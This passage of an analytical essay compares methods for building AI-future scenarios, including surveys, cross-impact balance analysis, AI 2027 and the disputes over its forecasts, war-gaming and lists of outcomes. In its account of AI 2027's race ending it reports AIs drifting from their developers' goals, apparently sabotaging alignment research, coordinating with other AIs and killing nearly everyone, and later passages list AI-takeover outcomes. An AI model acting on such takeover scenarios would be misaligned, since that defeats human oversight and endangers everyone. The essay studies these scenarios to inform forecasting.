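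The scores, however, are ratings rather than probabilities. Kilian asked respondents to rank conditions from most to least plausible and told them that the exercise was not about prediction. The likelihood scores of the three timelines add up to 1.51, while the probabilities of three periods that together cover every date would add up to 1. (The periods overlap slightly in the survey's definitions, but far too little to explain the difference.) Kilian and colleagues write many of their ratings as percentages, which makes them easy to mistake for probabilities. By contrast, the appliedAI Institute's *Preparing for the Age of AI*, a German outlook for the next three years, gives probabilities that add up to 100 per cent: 5 per cent that AI progress will level off, 50 per cent that it will continue at its recent pace and 45 per cent that it will accelerate.

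An average of 0.53 therefore means only that respondents put the two conditions, taken together, near the middle of the scale. A planner could use it to help decide which topics to discuss first, but not to tell whether the conditions would occur together, because the team had told respondents to judge each one independently. For example, AI staying about as capable as in 2022 (0.27) and a fast takeoff to superintelligence (0.45) average 0.36, even though they contradict each other. A slow takeoff (0.33) and weaker safety coordination between companies (0.39) have the same average, and they could easily occur together.

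#### How many conditions were there?

A cross-consistency assessment should have removed the contradictory pairs, but judging from the study's numbers, it appears to have removed few or none. Kilian and colleagues reach 15,116,544 by multiplying the numbers of conditions in the 14 dimensions, which are four 4s and ten 3s. They report 47 conditions, but those numbers add up to 46, and the appendix also defines 46 conditions for these dimensions.

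The reported number of pairs is too high for either 46 or 47 conditions. With 46 there are at most 1,035 pairs, or 981 if the two conditions must come from different dimensions, and with 47 there are at most 1,081. A fifteenth dimension probably explains the difference. It appears in the appendix and in *Definitions for Conditions*, a document linked to the survey, and consists of three ways in which superintelligence could emerge from networks of simpler systems. Labels that seem to refer to these three also appear in the study's network analysis. Adding them to the 46 makes 49 conditions and 1,119 pairs from different dimensions, one fewer than the reported number.

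If this is right, the assessment removed almost nothing except pairs from within the same dimension, such as slow takeoff with fast takeoff. The clustering would then have included the contradictory pair of 2022-level AI and a fast takeoff.

#### Grouping by score or by content

A deeper problem with the clustering is that k-means grouped conditions by how similar their scores were, regardless of what the conditions were about. The condition that advanced AI takes more than 40 years to arrive scored 0.34 for impact and 0.43 for likelihood. The condition that today's safety techniques will also work on far stronger systems scored 0.34 and 0.42. The algorithm therefore treated the two as almost identical, though they have little to do with each other.

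The effect is clearest in Emergence, which combines a fast takeoff (0.88 for impact), an arms race (0.86), power-seeking AI (0.84), a timeline under 20 years (0.78), a single centralised developer (0.75) and an origin in the Asia-Pacific region (0.66). Respondents had rated each condition as fairly or very dangerous, and the method combined the dangerous conditions into one story. They had not said that an Asia-Pacific developer would make a fast takeoff more likely.

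Kilian and colleagues looked for links between conditions by calculating how strongly their ratings correlated. Some correlations were above 0.99, and the team took strong ones as a sign that a change in one condition could influence another. But a correlation between ratings shows only that people who score one condition highly tend to score the other highly too. Someone who expects dramatic change may give both high scores without believing that either causes the other.

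A German team, Burmeister, Fink and colleagues (2019), had already clustered AI scenarios in a way that avoids this problem. Their *Szenario-Report* describes how AI might change work by 2030, using 24 variables, most with four possible values. (Four values for every variable would give 4²⁴, or about 281 trillion, combinations.) The team scored how well each value fitted with each of the others, and software used these scores to assemble and select whole combinations. A cluster analysis then grouped combinations with similar content, and an expert survey helped the team check the groups and merge some of them. This produced six scenarios, ranging from one where AI barely affects work to one where society no longer revolves around paid jobs. The team asked people which futures they expected and which they wanted only after building the scenarios.

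Researchers have also found better ways to ask experts about likelihood and impact. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study, in which a panel answers the same questions over several rounds. For each risk, the 272 experts distributed probability across levels of harm within five years, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this for two scenarios, one in which organisations and governments continue their existing practices and one in which they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The answers are therefore actual probabilities, each tied to a specific scenario. But the researchers wrote both scenarios beforehand, so the answers measure the danger in each scenario and were not used to choose the scenarios.

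#### The timelines four years later

Respondents in 2022 gave their highest timeline rating, 0.66, to advanced AI arriving in 20 to 40 years. Kilian and colleagues defined advanced AI as a system able to complete most human cognitive tasks. Forecast dates have since moved earlier. In July 2026, the median forecast on Metaculus, a public forecasting platform, was September 2027 for the first "weakly general" AI and November 2030 for the first general AI. Kilian and colleagues had cited forecasts for both milestones. According to *A visualization of changing AGI timelines*, every tracked forecaster who changed their estimate between January and April 2026 moved it earlier.

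Stricter definitions give later dates. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, reports forecasts of when AI will outperform leading professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median year was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, people with an outstanding forecasting record. Both dates fall within the scenario survey's middle period. But the scenario survey used a much less demanding definition, and under it the short timeline looks far more likely than respondents thought. Respondents rightly considered it unlikely that AI would stay about as capable as in 2022, and events have since ruled that out.

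This makes the set hard to use today. Only one of the four futures, Emergence, has a short timeline, and it also has a fast takeoff and a single secretive developer outside the West. A reader who expects several competing American companies to develop advanced AI by 2035 will not find that future in the set, although the survey included all the conditions for it.

### Cross-impact balance analysis

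Cross-impact methods examine how the variables affect each other, which the 2022 survey left out. Gordon and Hayward introduced the first version in 1968. Experts estimate how likely various events are and how each event would change the chances of the others. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (2023) suggests that companies trying to build artificial general intelligence should use this technique for particularly important decisions, for example to understand how competition might develop over the next few years, but warns that it is very complex. Some critics think rough expert judgements are too weak a basis for such elaborate calculations.

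Wolfgang Weimer-Jehle of the University of Stuttgart developed a simpler version, cross-impact balance analysis, in 2001 and described it in detail in 2006. It needs no probabilities. Experts score how strongly each state of one variable would promote or hinder each state of another, usually from −3 (strongly hinders) to +3 (strongly promotes). The scores form a table called a cross-impact matrix.

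To test a scenario, the analyst takes the rows of the states it contains and adds up the scores in each column. A scenario is consistent if, within every variable, the chosen state has the highest total or ties for it. In symbols, let zᵢ be the state chosen for variable i, and let C(zᵢ → l) be the score for its effect on state l of another variable, j. The total support for l is

θⱼ(l) = Σ C(zᵢ → l), summed over all variables i other than j

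and the scenario is consistent if θⱼ(zⱼ) ≥ θⱼ(l) for every variable j and every state l of that variable.

The rule is much stricter than a cross-consistency assessment, which checks only whether two values can exist in the same world. Under the rule, the rest of the scenario must also support each state at least as strongly as any alternative. *Properties of Cross-Impact Balance Analysis* (Weimer-Jehle, 2009) illustrates this with five people who influence each other's opinions. Each can agree with a statement, disagree or be indifferent, which gives 3⁵, or 243, combinations. Only two are consistent. Everyone is indifferent in one, and in the other Nancy and Max agree while the other three disagree. Tom and Ray hold the same opinion in both, although neither influences the other directly, so a check of pairs could not have found this connection.

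#### A worked example with invented numbers

The same method can be applied to AI using three variables. Progress is capped (people hold AI below what is technically possible), steady or runaway; the leading governments cooperate or compete; and alignment is solved or unsolved. That makes 12 combinations (3 × 2 × 2). **All the scores below are invented**, and chosen so that each of the three broad families appears once. Each row shows how one state affects the states of the other variables.

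| | Capped | Steady | Runaway | Cooperate | Compete | Solved | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Progress: capped** | – | – | – | +2 | −2 | −2 | +2 |
| **Progress: steady** | – | – | – | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| **Progress: runaway** | – | – | – | −3 | +3 | −3 | +3 |
| **Governments: cooperate** | +1 | +1 | −2 | – | – | +1 | −1 |
| **Governments: compete** | −3 | 0 | +3 | – | – | −1 | +1 |
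| **Alignment: solved** | −2 | +2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – | – |
| **Alignment: unsolved** | +1 | −1 | 0 | +1 | −1 | – | – |

Consider runaway progress with competing governments and unsolved alignment. Adding up the rows for these three states gives the following totals:

- **Progress:** capped −3 + 1 = −2, steady 0 − 1 = −1, runaway 3 + 0 = 3
- **Governments:** cooperate −3 + 1 = −2, compete 3 − 1 = 2
- **Alignment:** solved −3 − 1 = −4, unsolved 3 + 1 = 4

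The chosen state has the highest total in all three variables, so the scenario is consistent. It is a simple version of breakaway growth.

A scenario with steady progress, cooperating governments and unsolved alignment would pass a cross-consistency assessment, because any two of these could exist together. But the cross-impact scores make it inconsistent, because cooperation and unsolved alignment together give capped progress a total of 2 and steady progress a total of 0. Governments that can work together and don't trust the technology would tend to cap it.

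Only three of the 12 combinations pass the test:

| Progress | Governments | Alignment | Closest family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capped | Cooperate | Unsolved | Containment |
| Steady | Cooperate | Solved | Symbiosis |
| Runaway | Compete | Unsolved | Breakaway growth |

The containment scenario depends heavily on one judgement. The table scores a cap's effect on solving alignment as −2, on the reasoning that researchers would have no advanced systems on which to test their methods. Someone who thinks a cap would give researchers more time might change that row to +2 for solved and −2 for unsolved. The containment scenario would then fail, because solved alignment would have the higher total.

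To see what happens next, the analyst repeatedly moves every variable to its best-supported state, a procedure Weimer-Jehle calls succession. Alignment first changes to solved. With alignment solved and governments still cooperating, steady progress has a total of 3 and capped progress −1, so progress changes from capped to steady. No variable changes after that, and the result is the symbiosis scenario. Whether containment can last or leads to another scenario therefore depends on one disputed effect.

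#### Limits of the method

A combination that fails the test can still describe the world for years. In the invented table, steady progress with competing governments and unsolved alignment is inconsistent, because competition pushes progress towards the runaway state. Yet the world has been roughly like that for some time. The method finds states in which a system could settle, so it may exclude the long and dangerous periods before it does, which may matter most to a government that has to act now.

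Adding up the scores also assumes that each influence works separately. Cooperation between governments might slow AI only if inspectors can verify what companies are doing. A score for the effect of cooperation on progress can't include that condition, because it involves a third variable. The consistency test also doesn't measure how likely a scenario is. A score of −2 for a cap's effect on alignment is a guess about a situation nobody has seen, as were the ratings in the 2022 survey. Its advantage is that it covers one specific effect, so a critic can dispute that number and recalculate.

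A cross-impact matrix needs twice as many judgements as a cross-consistency assessment, because experts must judge the effect of capability on security, for example, separately from the effect of security on capability. For six variables with five values each, that means 750 judgements instead of 375. This workload helps to explain why researchers might prefer a survey with only two ratings per condition.

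#### Recent uses

Cross-impact balance analysis originated at ZIRIUS, a centre in Stuttgart, whose page *Cross-Impact Balance Analysis Lab* lists energy, climate and sustainability research as the method's typical fields. The Cascade Institute's *Cross-Impact Balance Analysis (CIB)* describes a broader project, a model of ten global systems with three to five possible states each. One of the ten is global governance, whose states range from minimal engagement to "thick global governance". As of late 2026, there seems to be no cross-impact balance study of the future of AI itself. The method would suit that subject, because experts can say more about how developments affect each other than about how likely each one is.

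However, AI has begun to do the experts' work. *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance* (Ross and Ross, 2026) used one language model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview, to simulate a panel of five experts on Germany's energy transition. The simulated panel agreed on 15 variables with three states each, which require 1,890 scores, and rated its confidence in each score from 1 to 5. Ross and Ross then varied the scores at random many times, with larger changes where confidence was low, and recorded how often each scenario remained consistent. The containment scenario in the invented example might do badly in such a test because it depends heavily on one disputed score.

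The transcripts of the simulated discussions run to more than 250,000 words, so anyone can look up the reasons behind a score. Few human panels leave such a record. But five experts played by one model are likely to share its blind spots, so their agreement is little stronger evidence than a single opinion. Ross and Ross mention that a different model could play each expert, which would help somewhat. They also warn that a scenario can pass the consistency test without making a coherent story.

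## Writing a single path in detail and playing it out

Some scenario writers set out to describe how one month leads to the next, which lists of variables and tables of scores leave open. They begin in the present, follow a single chain of events as far as they can, and let it fork only near the end. At every step they have to decide who acts, what that person knows and what happens as a result.

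The best-known example for AI is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025). Daniel Kokotajlo wrote a forerunner, the essay *What 2026 looks like*, in August 2021, before joining the AI company OpenAI. *AI 2027* credits that essay with predicting, more than a year before ChatGPT, that models would reason in written steps, that companies would use more computing power on each answer, and that there would be sweeping export controls on AI chips and $100 million training runs. It adds that the essay got many things wrong. For example, in a discussion at the blog Second Thoughts (2026), Kokotajlo confirmed having acknowledged that AI propaganda has been less effective than he feared in the essay. The list of successes is weak evidence of skill because Kokotajlo helped to choose them, but the predictions were specific enough for other people to check.

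### How the team wrote AI 2027

Kokotajlo and four co-authors published *AI 2027* on 3 April 2025. They wrote the scenario one period at a time, starting with the period up to mid-2025, until they reached an ending. Then they scrapped the draft and wrote it again in the same way. They drew on trends, feedback from more than 100 people and about 25 tabletop exercises, in which participants act out how events might unfold.

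Eli Lifland, one of the five, explained the process in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). The team's forecasts of computing power were ready early and went more or less straight into the story. Its models of when AI would reach various milestones came later and had much less influence. Moving the takeoff to 2028 or 2029 would have meant a lot of rewriting, so the team made few changes and used the models mainly to explain its reasoning. This is a real weakness of the method, because a long story in which every event depends on earlier ones is much harder to update than a score in a table.

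The team also had to balance detail against likelihood. Lifland thought there was perhaps a 10 or 20 per cent chance that AIs would have the specific goals they have in the story. The team chose those goals anyway, because any precise guess was unlikely to be right and a vague one would give readers nothing to dispute.

Choosing the most likely event at every step doesn't solve the problem. Suppose an extraordinary event has a 3 per cent chance of happening in any month. A writer who always picks the likelier option will leave it out every time, but the chance of at least one such event over 30 months is 1 − 0.97³⁰, or about 60 per cent. The writer would end up with an unusually quiet future. Lifland thinks the team probably included too few strange events, though each one would have given critics another event to call absurd.

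### The vote and the two endings

The story follows a fictional American company called OpenBrain. In early 2026, with help from its AI systems, it improves AI software 1.5 times as fast as people would alone. A year later the systems are close to automating all coding, and China steals the weights (the numbers that make up a trained system) of the leading model, which leaves it only a few months behind. During 2027 the systems improve themselves until they are superintelligent, while their goals drift away from their developers' goals. Staff see warning signs, including what looks like sabotage of alignment research. An employee quits and leaks a memo about the warning signs to the *New York Times*. A committee of government and company officials then votes on whether to keep racing or slow down.

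In the race ending, the AIs build successors that share their goals and spread through the company and the government. In 2028 robots begin building more robots. The United States and China agree to create an AI that will serve both countries, but the AIs on both sides are misaligned, so the agreement only combines two sets of goals that people never chose. By 2030 people still formally approve decisions but have little power, and the AIs kill nearly everyone with a biological weapon.

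In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain spends a few months switching to a safer way of building AI. The new systems seem aligned and turn out to be, though nobody has time to make sure. The US and China reach a similar agreement, but here only the Chinese AIs are misaligned.

The team wrote the race ending first, without setting out to reach it, and thought it was more likely than the other ending. They added the second ending to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same premises. Lifland also worried that a single ending would make the team look more certain than they were.

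The vote is not the only difference between the endings. In the slowdown ending, a few months also happen to be enough to solve alignment, so readers could easily overestimate how much the vote alone decides whether humanity survives. Lifland acknowledges that this took luck. The team tried to write a good ending in which alignment needed much longer, but could not find one with believable geopolitics. A matrix of variables would probably not have produced this result, since the combination "long slowdown, good outcome" looks consistent until someone tries to write down how governments would get there. Still, the result is only evidence about what a few writers found believable. The same group, the AI Futures Project, published a scenario built around a deliberate plan, *AI 2040: Plan A*, in July 2026.

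Because the fork comes late, the two endings also share almost everything that matters before the vote, including a very fast takeoff. A reader who doubts that AI will improve itself so quickly will learn little from either. Both paths belong to the breakaway growth family, at least until the end, and a pause of a few months is too short to count as containment.

### The most likely year and the median

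The title of *AI 2027* refers to the single year in which the team thought superhuman AI was most likely to arrive, though many readers took it to mean that the team expected superhuman AI that year. A forecaster's median is the date by which they think there is a 50 per cent chance that something will have happened, and the team's medians were later than 2027. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) defines AGI as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. It gives the medians for AGI when *AI 2027* was published as 2028 for Kokotajlo and 2031 for Lifland.

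An invented forecast shows how the most likely year and the median can differ. Suppose someone gives AGI a 5 per cent chance of arriving in 2026, 20 per cent in 2027, 15 per cent in 2028 and 10 per cent in 2029, and spreads the other 50 per cent thinly over later years. The most likely year is 2027, although it has only a one-in-five chance of being right. The median is the end of 2029. Gaps like this are common in forecasts of new technology because it can arrive decades later than expected, but not decades earlier.

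When the team published a new model at the end of 2025, several newspapers, including the *Guardian* and the *Independent*, compared its median results with the year the team had previously considered most likely, which made the delay look larger than it was. Kokotajlo's new median, December 2030, was almost four years after 2027 but only about two and a half years after Kokotajlo's old median. The newspapers were still right that the team now expected AGI later, and Lifland's median had moved even further, to the start of 2035. The team admits that it had not displayed its old medians prominently.

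The forecasts moved back to earlier dates within months. FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) attributes the change partly to faster growth in the length of tasks that AI could complete, which the team now thought was doubling every 4 months rather than every 5.5. Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that can replace a company's human programmers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

### How the dated predictions have fared

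Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, found that the quantities they had predicted were moving at about 65 per cent of the pace in the story, while most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. At 65 per cent of the pace, the takeoff that the story places in 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. They averaged by category because 7 of the 15 predictions concerned computing power. Counting every prediction equally would give 75 per cent.

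Six months later, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) put the pace at roughly 70 to 90 per cent. The results below come from both reviews.

| Subject | In *AI 2027* | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Annual revenue rate of the leading company in 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
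| A leading company is worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Lead of the top American company over its American rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |
| Gap between Chinese and American models in mid-2026 | About 6 months | About 7 months |
| China merges its AI projects and makes computing power a priority | Mid-2026 | No sign of it by August 2026 |

The improvement from 65 per cent to between 70 and 90 per cent is hard to interpret because the team removed old predictions for the later review, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, which were some of its worst misses. The best SWE-bench score, for example, started at 72 per cent and rose 2.5 points, not the 13 needed to match the story. Dropping expired predictions is reasonable for measuring the current pace, but less suitable for judging how good the original forecast was.

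One prediction for the end of 2026 looks likely to fail. Lifland and Kokotajlo wrote that, in a version of their old model consistent with the story, AI would complete coding tasks of about three working weeks, or 120 hours, with 80 per cent reliability. METR's figure for November was up to 27 hours, at only 50 per cent reliability. METR's harder new tasks explain part of the shortfall, but probably not all of it.

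Outsiders have judged the story at least as generously as the team has. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, reported in April 2026 that many of its details seemed "scarily close" to reality, and moved its own forecast for superhuman coders from 2032 to 2031. FutureSearch is not fully independent, since its forecasters had contributed to the original timeline forecast, as the most cautious contributors. Some of its parallels are also loose. In the story, people sympathetic to AI safety lose their positions inside the leading company. FutureSearch compares this with the Pentagon's decision to label all of Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused some of its terms. The hacking parallel is much closer. In the story, a model becomes a good hacker as a side effect of learning to code, and Anthropic reported the same thing about its Claude Mythos Preview, which found thousands of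 serious software flaws.

*AI 2027 Tracker* (2026), run by one person in Hamburg with no ties to the AI 2027 team, follows 53 predictions. In April 2026 it rated 27 of them as confirmed, ahead of schedule or on track, 4 as behind, 13 as "emerging" and 9 as not yet testable. The 27 make up 51 per cent of all the predictions, or 87 per cent of the 31 with a clear verdict. The tracker's main finding is that dangers have tended to arrive early and capabilities late. Its author says the hacking ability arrived about a year earlier than in the story.

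Nearly all of this evidence concerns the story's uneventful opening. As a reader commented at Second Thoughts, *AI 2027* is really two stories, one in which AI improves much as before until early 2027 and another in which it suddenly takes over most office work. Accurate predictions about the first do not show that the second will happen. The better early sign is how much AI speeds up AI research, which the team calls uplift, because the takeoff depends on it. A critical essay on the same blog pointed out that the team had scored uplift at only 17 per cent in its February review.

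Kokotajlo replied that the low score came mostly from the team overestimating uplift at the start, and that uplift had since grown at about the expected rate. Lifland, in a separate comment, read the 17 per cent as meaning progress 17 per cent slower than predicted, which is a very different claim, so the number deserves little weight. Kokotajlo's explanation is plausible, but a lower starting level still counts against the story's dates, because AI that contributes less to research takes longer to become able to do the research alone.

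### The dispute over the timeline model

The story came with a statistical model of when a superhuman coder would arrive, meaning an AI that can do any coding task as well as a top company's best engineer, and far faster and more cheaply. The most thorough attack on it came in June 2025 from a computational physicist, titotal, in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*. The model extended METR's measurements of the length of tasks that AI can complete. It gave roughly 40 per cent of its weight to a curve on which each doubling of that length takes 10 per cent less time than the one before. If the initial doubling takes time T₀, then all the doublings together take

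T₀ + 0.9T₀ + 0.81T₀ + … = T₀ / (1 − 0.9) = 10T₀

The total is finite even though the number of doublings is infinite. With the model's central value of 4.5 months for T₀, AI would be able to complete infinitely long tasks after 45 months, or around the start of 2029. The starting length does not appear in the formula, so it does not affect that date. A Reddit user tested this by changing the starting length from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The model still gave 2026 as the most likely arrival year for superhuman coders, with a median of 2035.

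As titotal concedes, an infinity in the formula does not invalidate the model, which stops using the curve once AI reaches a set threshold. The more serious complaint is that the team had little reason to choose this curve over others. To illustrate this, titotal drew six curves that could all be said to fit the data if one accepted plausible excuses for ignoring some points. Depending on the curve, superhuman coders were less than a year away, as much as ten years away, or would never arrive. A graph that the team had shared as its prediction turned out not to come from the model. The model also implied that AI had already accelerated research far more since 2022 than one of its forecasters believed.

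Lifland and Kokotajlo answered at length in *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines*. They acknowledged several of the errors and paid $500 each to titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson. Fixing the problems the two critics found, and a few others, moved the median in the simpler version of the model from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55 to about 30 per cent. One bug that titotal found accounted for nine months of the shift.

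They kept the curve, and now think they should have given it more weight. They argue that an AI better than people at tasks of every length could complete tasks of any length. If such an AI is possible with finite computing power, the length of task that AI can complete must at some point grow faster than exponentially. They also argue that very long tasks mostly need the same planning skills, so an AI that can handle a thousand-year task should need little more to handle a two-thousand-year one. Both arguments have some force for the distant end of the curve. But a forecast for the next few years depends on whether the acceleration has already begun and whether each doubling should take 10 per cent less time than the last or only 2 per cent less, and neither argument settles those questions.

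The broader disagreement is about whether to publish a weak model at all. Lifland and Kokotajlo say that people have to make decisions that depend on when AGI arrives, such as whether to go to law school, and that a flawed model combined with intuition is better than intuition alone. In titotal's view, a weak model is harmless as an intellectual exercise but dangerous once people base their lives on it. The size of the correction supports titotal's view of how much to trust the original numbers. But publishing the model also helped, because critics could not have found the bug in an intuition. Lifland had not fully trusted the model either, and his own median estimate for when a superhuman coder would arrive was 2030, later than the model's, to allow for unknown mistakes.

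### The pull of a vivid story

The story remained coherent despite the critique, since the team had mostly written it before the model was finished. But according to titotal, people took it so seriously because it combined a gripping story with apparently rigorous research. Almost a million people visited the website in the first few weeks. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called the story undeniably vivid, with touches of a thriller, and noted that US Vice President JD Vance claimed to have read it (Marcus, in *The “AI 2027” Scenario*).

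*AI 2027* was written as a scenario partly to achieve this reach. Lifland said on the AXRP podcast that a scenario feels more real and pressing than an abstract argument, and that people are more likely to finish it. But someone who has read only one scenario may treat it as the default future. A government that planned only for *AI 2027* would prepare for Chinese spies and a misaligned superintelligence, but not for a decade of slow progress or a collapse in investment.

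Kokotajlo and colleagues tried to counter this by offering prizes for alternative scenarios, though a prize can't ensure that a scenario reaches a million readers. One entry was *Slopworld*, by titotal, who said it was not a forecast.

### Role-play

A scenario's writers also control every character in it, so the president, the Chinese leadership and the AI all act as the same few people think they would. In a role-play, different players control different actors. The players have their own aims and often don't know what the others intend. They can refuse a deal that the designer expected them to accept, or find one that nobody had considered.

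Avin surveys methods for exploring AI futures, including fiction and expert studies, and places role-plays among the perhaps most promising ones, provided that they are realistic and use real data. That conclusion led directly to *Intelligence Rising*, a game about the development of advanced AI in which teams of players represent governments and AI companies. In each round they negotiate, choose policies and decide which research to fund. The rules set out which AI capabilities have to come before others. Facilitators judge the consequences of each team's choices, and those choices determine how the game ends.

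*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), by Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and colleagues, draws on 43 games played over four years. Races between teams repeatedly made the simulated world less stable. Players often reached international agreements but had trouble making them robust. Cybersecurity mattered a great deal, and an unexpected crisis could change the direction of a game. *AI 2027* includes similar events in the theft of OpenBrain's model and the deal between two misaligned AIs.

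This similarity supports the story only modestly. The findings come from the facilitators' experience of a game that some of them designed, and every game shares the same basic rules. If 30 of 43 games ended in an arms race, that would not mean the chance of a real one was 70 per cent, because different rules might have produced 10 arms races. Players also make decisions in an afternoon that would take a government months, and nobody loses a real election or war as a result.

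Games are better at showing that something can happen than at showing how often it would. If players who want an agreement keep failing to make it last, officials have a reason to work on verification before they need it, however likely a race is. Repeating a game also shows how far events can diverge from the same starting position, which a single story cannot show. *AI 2027* follows one path to a single fork, although its team had results from about 25 exercises. A short account of how each exercise ended would have given readers a better idea of how many other paths the players found.

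## Lists of long-term outcomes and the criteria that separate them

Some writers list possible long-term outcomes without describing how they would come about. Their lists have between three and twelve entries. Each writer sorts by a different criterion, such as how large civilisation becomes or who controls the AI, so two futures that share an entry in one list can fall under separate entries in another.

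### Lists about civilisation as a whole

Dator (2009), in *Alternative Futures at the Manoa School*, sorts pictures of the future that people already hold. Working at the University of Hawaii, Dator collected them from company plans, laws, science fiction, opinion polls and students, and concluded that nearly all belonged to one of four types:

- Continued growth: the economy keeps growing, as almost all official plans assume.
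- Collapse: society breaks down, for whatever reason, and people either die out or live at a lower level of development.
- Discipline: people give up endless growth and organise life around survival, fair shares or a common creed.
- Transformation: technology, especially robotics, AI and genetic engineering, turns humanity into something "posthuman".

AI mostly falls under transformation. In one transformation scenario, written for students of space exploration, artificially intelligent, genetically engineered beings do almost all the work, and humans are one kind of intelligence among many. Discipline is the closest to containment, although its proponents usually worry about resources and values rather than machines.

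Dator also writes that all four types are equally probable in the long run. This is hard to accept, because the probabilities would then depend on how one divides the list. The space exercise had five futures, two of them versions of continued growth. Equal probabilities would give growth 25 per cent in the list of four and 40 per cent in the list of five. Treating the types as equally probable makes sense in a workshop, since it stops participants from dismissing the futures they dislike, but it is not evidence about what will happen.

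In *The Future of Humanity* (2009), the philosopher Nick Bostrom sorts long-term outcomes into four families by one quantity, the level of technological capability over time. Capability can end with human extinction, repeatedly rise and collapse, level off at a plateau, or climb until life is posthuman. Life counts as posthuman if it has at least one of several features, such as a population above a trillion, a life expectancy above 500 years, or any change of similar size. A world where AI cares for everyone and a world where it keeps a few people in cages would probably both count as posthuman, so this list does little to distinguish AI futures.

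It is much better on how long a future can last. Suppose each cycle of collapse and recovery has a chance p of ending for good, either in extinction or in a posthuman world. The chance that the pattern survives n cycles is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If p, the chance that the pattern ends in any given cycle, is 5 per cent, the chance that it lasts through 50 cycles is about 8 per cent. That chance shrinks towards zero with more cycles unless p falls fast enough, so Bostrom considers the pattern less likely to continue over longer periods.

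Baum, Armstrong and colleagues (2019), in *Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization*, look up to a trillion years ahead and sort trajectories by whether civilisation stays roughly level, shrinks or expands. Their four classes are status quo, catastrophe, technological transformation and astronomical trajectories, in which civilisation spreads into space. They count any civilisation that traces back to today's humans as human, even if machines lead it, so they don't have to decide what is still human after a billion years. But a civilisation of AIs that had killed everyone could then count as a continuation of human civilisation, and for most readers of AI scenarios the difference between those two outcomes matters more than any other.

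### Lists about humans and AI

*Life 3.0* (Tegmark, 2017) describes twelve outcomes, and *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarises each in a sentence or two. A summary on the website Innovation Vista groups them by whether superintelligence and humanity coexist (five outcomes), something prevents superintelligence (four), or humanity goes extinct (three). This puts the zookeeper, an AI that keeps some people in conditions they lament, in the same group as the protector god, an AI that makes people happy. Tegmark also compares the outcomes in a table of yes-or-no properties, which is more flexible because two outcomes can share one property and differ in another.

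Craig Mundie, a former head of research and strategy at Microsoft, has a shorter list, with three ways the co-evolution of humans and AI could end: irrelevance, in which people stop mattering; symbiosis, in which people and AI live together to the benefit of both; and hybridisation, in which they merge. All three assume that nothing cuts the co-evolution short, so none covers a future in which humanity halts AI or destroys itself first.

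Borretti (2026), in *Possible Futures*, a blog post from November, states the sorting questions openly by arranging them in a tree. It has six questions and ten endings, eight of which follow from the answers:

- **Does AI become superintelligent?**
  - No. Does it automate almost all jobs anyway?
    - No: Enduring Complementarity
    - Yes: Permanent Underclass
  - Yes. Do people solve alignment?
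    - No. Is the result fatal?
      - Yes: Classic Doom
      - No: Orion's Arm, where AI leaves people alone and settles elsewhere in space
    - Yes. Does AI follow an impersonal system of values or its operator's intent?
      - Values: The Singleton, a single AI that rules over everyone
      - Intent. How many superintelligences are there?
        - One: The World State
        - A few: Power Concentration
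        - Many: MAD World

The other two endings branch off directly from the present. In Misuse Doom, AI helps end the world by following orders, perhaps by speeding up work at a laboratory that accidentally starts a pandemic. In Butlerian Jihad, named after the crusade against thinking machines in the novel *Dune*, people stop the development of superintelligence, possibly through an international agreement.

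The tree is useful partly because it shows that a good answer to one question does not guarantee a good outcome. For example, solving alignment can lead to The Singleton, whose values might rank a large mass of insects above a human being. The number of superintelligences matters only on the branch where they obey their operators, because Borretti expects the first AI aligned to impersonal values to prevent any others.

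*The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI*, by Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, sorts experts' beliefs rather than futures. According to the dominance doctrine, whoever first builds superintelligence will control it and be able to overpower everyone else. According to the extinction doctrine, nobody will control it, and humanity will probably die out or permanently lose its power. People who hold the replacement doctrine expect AI to take over some or most human tasks without overturning the existing economic and political order.

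Two questions are enough to separate these doctrines. The first is whether AI will overturn the existing order. People who doubt this hold the replacement doctrine. The second question, which divides everyone else, is whether developers will be able to keep superintelligence under control. The two sides can still agree about how powerful it will be.

People are harder to sort than futures, though, because one person can fit under several doctrines. Amadori and colleagues cite Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, in their account of the dominance doctrine. They also give his estimate of a 10 to 25 per cent chance of catastrophe under the extinction doctrine, and treat an essay of his as an example of the replacement doctrine. They acknowledge that many experts hedge in this way. None of the doctrines predicts that people will agree to stop, although two of the four authors work at ControlAI,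 a group that campaigns for such an agreement. Amadori and colleagues probably left this outcome out because it is something they recommend rather than something many experts forecast.

### Six recurring questions

The lists differ in length and purpose, but most of their divisions come from six questions. Futures that differ on one of these questions may look alike in other ways.

| Question | Futures that it separates |
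|---|---|
| Do people hold AI below a ceiling? | A ban on superintelligence, and AI that levels off by itself |
| Can people still correct or stop AI? | The dominance doctrine and the extinction doctrine |
| Does AI need people's consent and labour to keep growing? | AI that complements workers, and AI that builds its own hardware |
| Do both sides gain? | Mundie's symbiosis and irrelevance |
| Is the arrangement stable? | A permanent plateau and recurrent collapse |
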